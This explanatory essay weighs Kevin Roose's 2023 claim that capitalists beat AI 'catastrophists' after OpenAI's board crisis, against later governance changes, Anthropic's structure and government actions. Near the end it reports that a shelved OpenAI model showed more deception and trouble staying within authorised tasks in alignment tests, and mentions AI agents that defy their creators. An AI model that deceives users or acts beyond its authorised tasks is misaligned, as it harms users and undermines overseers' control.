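Monday's episode included the claims that OpenAI "may have died" over the weekend and that the tender offer was doomed. In print, Roose wrote more cautiously that the sale "may fall apart." Jones called the sale "effectively dead on arrival" the same day.

Both forecasts were wrong. Thrive Capital led the purchase of employees' shares in early 2024, and by May 2026 investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion. But the danger was real on Monday, and Murati and Sutskever both later testified that they had feared the company would not survive. The hosts mistakenly treated the board's refusal on Sunday night as final, when the prospect of OpenAI's collapse was the directors' strongest reason to back down.

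## The argument that A.I. belongs to the capitalists

On the short episode of 22 November, Roose said that the capitalists had beaten the "catastrophists". In his column that day he turned the remark into an argument and renamed the sides Team Capitalism and Team Leviathan. He made four claims:

1. The crisis was above all a fight between people who saw AI as a profitable tool and people who saw it as a dangerous creature.
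2. The directors who lost their seats held the fearful vision, and their replacements held the commercial one.
3. Cautious people might still sit on OpenAI's board, but they could no longer veto its plans or shut the company down.
4. With so much money at stake, people who wanted to slow AI down were unlikely to control it for long.

Only the claim about money reaches much beyond OpenAI, and Roose introduced it with a "perhaps".

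### A tool or a leviathan

In the column, which Portside carries in full, Roose describes two views of A.I. In one, it is a tool like the steam engine or the personal computer, which could bring prosperity and "make gobs of money" for businesses. In the other, it is a leviathan, "something closer to an alien life form", which people must restrain before it takes over and kills everyone.

Roose called the fight between these visions the most important thing about the crisis. The subheading, which attributes the fight "at least partly" to them, is closer to the truth. The directors' distrust of Altman explains the firing better than any theory of AI does. A board that saw AI as an ordinary tool could also have fired a chief executive it didn't believe.

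The two visions are also compatible. Altman had voiced both hope and fear in his interview with Roose a week earlier. WIRED's *Sam Altman's Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse* recalls that he told Congress in May 2023 he feared the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". The article also quotes Rayid Ghani of Carnegie Mellon University, who thought such talk distracted people from job losses and discrimination already happening. Ghani belongs to neither of Roose's teams, and neither do the many other critics who wanted to restrain AI companies without believing in a leviathan.

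A defender of Roose could reply that conduct matters more than professed belief, so someone who fears AI as a leviathan but still builds it as fast as investors will fund it is, for practical purposes, on Team Capitalism. But that would make the teams' disagreement about what to do with AI, whereas Roose defined them by what they thought AI was.

His ending, where he wrote "Now, the utopians are in the driver's seat", has the same problem. Someone who thinks AI is the next steam engine may be a keen investor but is hardly a utopian. Both sides of the board's vote included people who expected AGI to remake human life.

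### The directors who left and the directors who came

Roose described Sutskever, Toner and McCauley as typical of the academics, futurists and computer scientists who thought hard about AI a decade earlier and viewed it with "a mix of fear and awe". Of their successors, he called Taylor a seasoned deal maker, who had led the sale of Twitter to Musk, and Summers "the Ur-capitalist".

Adam D'Angelo, who voted for the firing and kept his seat, doesn't fit this argument. Roose mentions him only as Quora's chief executive and the one holdover from the old board. Sutskever fits poorly too, because he changed sides without renouncing his fears about superintelligence.

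Taylor later spoke of OpenAI in terms that Team Leviathan might have used. He said its aim was "building artificial general intelligence", whereas his other company, Sierra, was "creating a product for enterprises". But that is an easy thing for a chairman to say, and Roose was broadly right about the new directors' backgrounds. In March 2024 Altman rejoined the board along with three new members, all of whom had experience running large organisations. Axios' *AI's destiny* pointed out that the board no longer had any specialists in AI ethics and was unlikely to block a strategy that previous directors had lost their seats for questioning.

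Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who studies the safety and robustness of AI, joined OpenAI's board that August. Roose had acknowledged that OpenAI might appoint someone like him, but thought it would make little difference without a veto.

### What happened to the veto

Roose's claim was wrong about the law in November 2023. The Economist's *Non-profit motives* observed that week that the new directors would "retain the same unchecked powers" unless OpenAI reformed its structure. A majority could still add or remove directors, and the board answered only to itself, so Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo could have fired Altman again.

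The new directors were much less likely to want to fire Altman. The Economist expected them to be more attuned to investors, and everyone had now seen how the staff and Microsoft would respond. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who helped found effective altruism, told WIRED, "It turns out that they couldn't fire him, and that was bad." He added that if the old board had been powerless all along, it was probably good for people to find out.

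Roose may only have meant that a few cautious directors would be outvoted by the others. That was also true of the old board, where the three outsiders needed Sutskever's vote to act.

Roose expected Microsoft to gain a larger voice and possibly a board seat. It got a nonvoting board observer. *OpenAI's Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity*, an opinion piece in Scientific American, said this meant that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, would directly influence everything OpenAI did. Microsoft gave up the role in July 2024, while competition regulators were examining its ties to OpenAI. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computers, so its influence had never depended on having a place on the board.

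The larger legal changes came in 2025. OpenAI had planned to free its for-profit arm from the nonprofit's control and turn it into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. That May, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, it agreed to keep the nonprofit in charge. Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) described Altman as "only partway toward his goal". *OpenAI claims nonprofit will retain nominal control* noted that investors still got something they wanted, the removal of the cap on their profits. The restructuring took effect in October, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation.

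| | November 2023 | After October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Its board controls the for-profit arm and can dismiss the chief executive | It appoints the company's directors and can replace them |
| Directors' duty | The mission | The mission alone on safety and security; on other matters, shareholders' interests count too |
| Power to stop a release | A majority of the board | The foundation's safety and security committee |
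| Investors' profits | Capped | Uncapped |
| Nonprofit's financial interest | Whatever profit remains above the caps, plus a small share | A stake of about 26 percent |

According to *The OpenAI governance transition*, the nonprofit's own share of capped profits was reportedly 2 percent by the end of the old structure, because OpenAI kept selling shares to investors and giving them to employees. On paper, the nonprofit's new stake is worth far more, unless OpenAI makes the enormous profits that the caps were designed for.

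Kolter chairs the safety committee, which can halt a release even when a model meets the company's own risk thresholds. Advocates of caution now have a veto, which Roose predicted they would not have. Delaware's attorney general made this power one of the conditions for not opposing the restructuring.

The committee's power to stop an unsafe model is narrower than the power the directors used in 2023, because it doesn't let the committee dismiss a chief executive for being evasive. To do that, the foundation would have to rely on the company's directors or replace them. When the restructuring took effect, all the foundation's directors except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so they would have been overruling their own decisions as company directors.

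The jury rejected Musk's suit, so it did not undo any of this. He had loudly opposed OpenAI's plan to end the nonprofit's control, but when OpenAI dropped the plan, it credited civic leaders and the two attorneys general.

### Whether money had to win

Many people agreed with Roose about the role of money. According to MIT News, the MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson wrote in the Los Angeles Times that Altman's return confirmed that AI belonged to people "focused on speed and profits". In *No one person should be trusted here*, Marcus quotes a commentator who wrote, just before Altman's return, that OpenAI's structure had been "basically a time bomb" since the company came to depend on Microsoft in 2019.

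These writers mostly describe the result, while *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter of the Harvard Law Review's survey, offers a mechanism. It builds on work by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales on public companies with costly social commitments. Suppose a bidder offers shareholders a higher price for their shares and plans to drop the commitment. Many shareholders may dislike the plan, but each knows that one small holding won't decide the outcome, so they sell. Directors who see this coming drop the commitment first, to keep their jobs.

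OpenAI's founders had protected the board against shareholders. But the company paid employees partly in equity, and Microsoft, its main supplier of computing power, had a large claim on future profits. Employees and Microsoft therefore had a shareholder's interest in profit, and unlike ordinary shareholders, they could cripple the company by withdrawing their labor or computing power. The Law Review calls them "superstakeholders". During the crisis, some outside investors were considering valuing OpenAI's equity at zero, so employees could lose more than the tender offer.

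This account is better than Roose's. The decisive threat came from the staff, though he described the outcome as a triumph of corporate interests. The mechanism also suggests remedies. A company could give employees more shares if it met safety goals, or borrow on terms that became more expensive if it abandoned its mission. The Law Review doubts that either would work well, because some harms would appear long after a three-year share award had paid out and few investors would want the debt. It recommends that citizens who think AI is dangerous not leave the problem to private companies.

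One boardroom defeat is weak evidence that financial interests always win. David Shrier of Imperial College Business School told WIRED that OpenAI had outgrown its directors' ability to oversee it. He said ChatGPT reached 100 million users in six weeks, which is "barely enough time to schedule a board meeting." The directors had also rushed the firing and refused to explain it. If a better-prepared board could have won, its defeat was not inevitable.

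The restructuring was in some ways a fairer test, because investors had time to press their case. In two funding rounds, they had reportedly secured the right to reclaim $26.6 billion if OpenAI did not end the nonprofit's control by certain deadlines. Two state officials opposed this, and the nonprofit kept control. The investors still gained a good deal, because the restructuring removed the caps on their profits.

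Going public may bring the pressure that Hart and Zingales originally described. According to Axios' *AI arms race approaches IPO reckoning* (2026), the AI race had become so expensive by early 2026 that it was pushing even the strongest companies toward the stock market.

### Anthropic, the "vestige"

Roose knew Anthropic well when he wrote the column. He had visited the company that summer and found so much dread there that he compared himself to a food writer at a restaurant where the staff would talk only about food poisoning. In November he listed Anthropic, a public benefit corporation, among "the last vestiges of the old era of A.I."

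As a forecast, this was badly wrong. In June 2026, DW's *Why Anthropic has the edge over OpenAI in IPO race* reported that both companies could be worth close to a trillion dollars. By November, Anthropic had gone public and was one of the largest companies in the world, according to WNYC's *Kevin Roose on a Year of A.I. Boom and Backlash*. OpenAI had meanwhile adopted the legal form that Roose had considered outdated.

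That form may have spread partly because it requires so little of companies. Courts rarely second-guess how directors balance profit against a public purpose, and the public can't sue them over it. Anthropic added a stronger mechanism, a trust whose special shares let it elect three of the company's five directors under the terms the Law Review describes. The trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the outcome. But according to Anthropic's lawyers, only the company and its larger shareholders can sue the trustees, and they have little reason to sue them for allowing something unsafe and profitable.

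In early 2026 Anthropic refused to relax its restrictions on military use of its models, and the US government responded by declaring it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued to remove the label. *Caps out, knives out* recounts how it lost out to OpenAI and xAI, which won classified defence contracts. The refusal is hard to explain as a simple drift toward profit, but it did not stop the Pentagon from getting AI from other companies.

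If Roose's point about governance that slows AI down was that a company with safety-minded founders and an unusual board could not prosper, Anthropic proves him wrong. But he may have meant that no such company would hold back the technology for long, in which case Anthropic is closer to an example in his favour. Dubach (2026), in *Two Anthropics*, observes that Anthropic's safety mission requires it to build frontier models, and that its commercial success is increasingly in tension with that mission. Anthropic hoped its example would lead rivals to adopt better safety practices. Several have similar frameworks, but Dubach notes that shared pressure from regulators could also explain this.

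### Brakes that belong to neither team

The column ends with "Full speed ahead," but the industry has not always moved at that pace since. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters, which cited The Wall Street Journal. The Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

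OpenAI, which Roose had assigned to the capitalists, held back a product on safety grounds. But a purely commercial company might have done the same, since customers don't want an agent that deceives them, and OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The decision therefore doesn't show that Team Leviathan had won. A long delay that let a rival overtake OpenAI would be much stronger evidence against Roose.

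Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* reported that in 2026 OpenAI also called for an international organisation that could coordinate "slowing frontier development when needed". The request is surprising from utopians moving at full speed, but it commits OpenAI to little, since the company would slow down only if its competitors did.

Neither of Roose's two teams includes governments. That week, Nicolas Moës of the Future Society, a think tank, told WIRED that "governments are the only ones who can say no to investors." On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) described the resulting arrangements as licensing in practice.

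The government stopped a frontier model more abruptly than any director has, and no investor could prevent it. But it wanted control over AI rather than profit or caution, so it does not belong on Team Leviathan. Earlier the same year, it had punished Anthropic for keeping restrictions that the Pentagon wanted removed.

### Roose's later account

Roose has since left the Times. According to his website, he writes for The Atlantic and presents a new podcast, Machine Gods, with Newton. His 2026 book, *The AGI Chronicles*, draws on more than 150 interviews with people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

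Much of Roose's work now concerns the fears he assigned to the losing side in 2023. In the column, he called the events that worried that side "theoretical". In 2026, on the Daily episode "A.I. Is Outsmarting Its Creators", he discussed incidents that researchers said had already happened. CBS News' *Kevin Roose on AI* presents the book as an account of how the industry ended up with AI agents that defy their creators.

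He also describes the winners differently. NPR's *Kevin Roose on the quasi-religious pursuit of artificial general intelligence* (2026) says the book reminds readers that the billionaires behind AI have been fighting over the danger of rogue systems for a decade or more. VandeHei (2026), in *How to think about the AI gods*, drew on it to explain what drives Altman, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis. People in a quasi-religious pursuit could well be the utopians described at the column's end, but they fit poorly with its opening, where the winning side sees AI as a useful machine that will make money.

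Roose's reporting on OpenAI's early years makes the division between the teams even less clear. Long Yue's Chinese article *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事* summarises what Roose published in The Atlantic in September 2026. According to five people, Brockman and Sutskever devised a plan in 2017 to raise money by auctioning rights to OpenAI's future AGI among governments, reasoning that states would eventually seize the technology anyway. OpenAI says it briefly considered becoming an international project but never considered selling AGI to any country. If the five people are right, Sutskever had once proposed selling rights to AGI, although Roose had placed him among those who wanted to protect AI from capitalism.

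Amodei objected that the plan would worsen an arms race. He left in 2020, partly because he disliked OpenAI's commercial turn and partly because he thought Altman was two-faced. He had begun recording occasions when he believed Altman had misled him. During private testing of GPT-3, for example, he asked for the list of approved customers, and he later said he had found a longer one that Altman never mentioned. In 2023, the board fired Altman for a lack of candour, much the same complaint that had led Anthropic's founders to leave OpenAI three years earlier.
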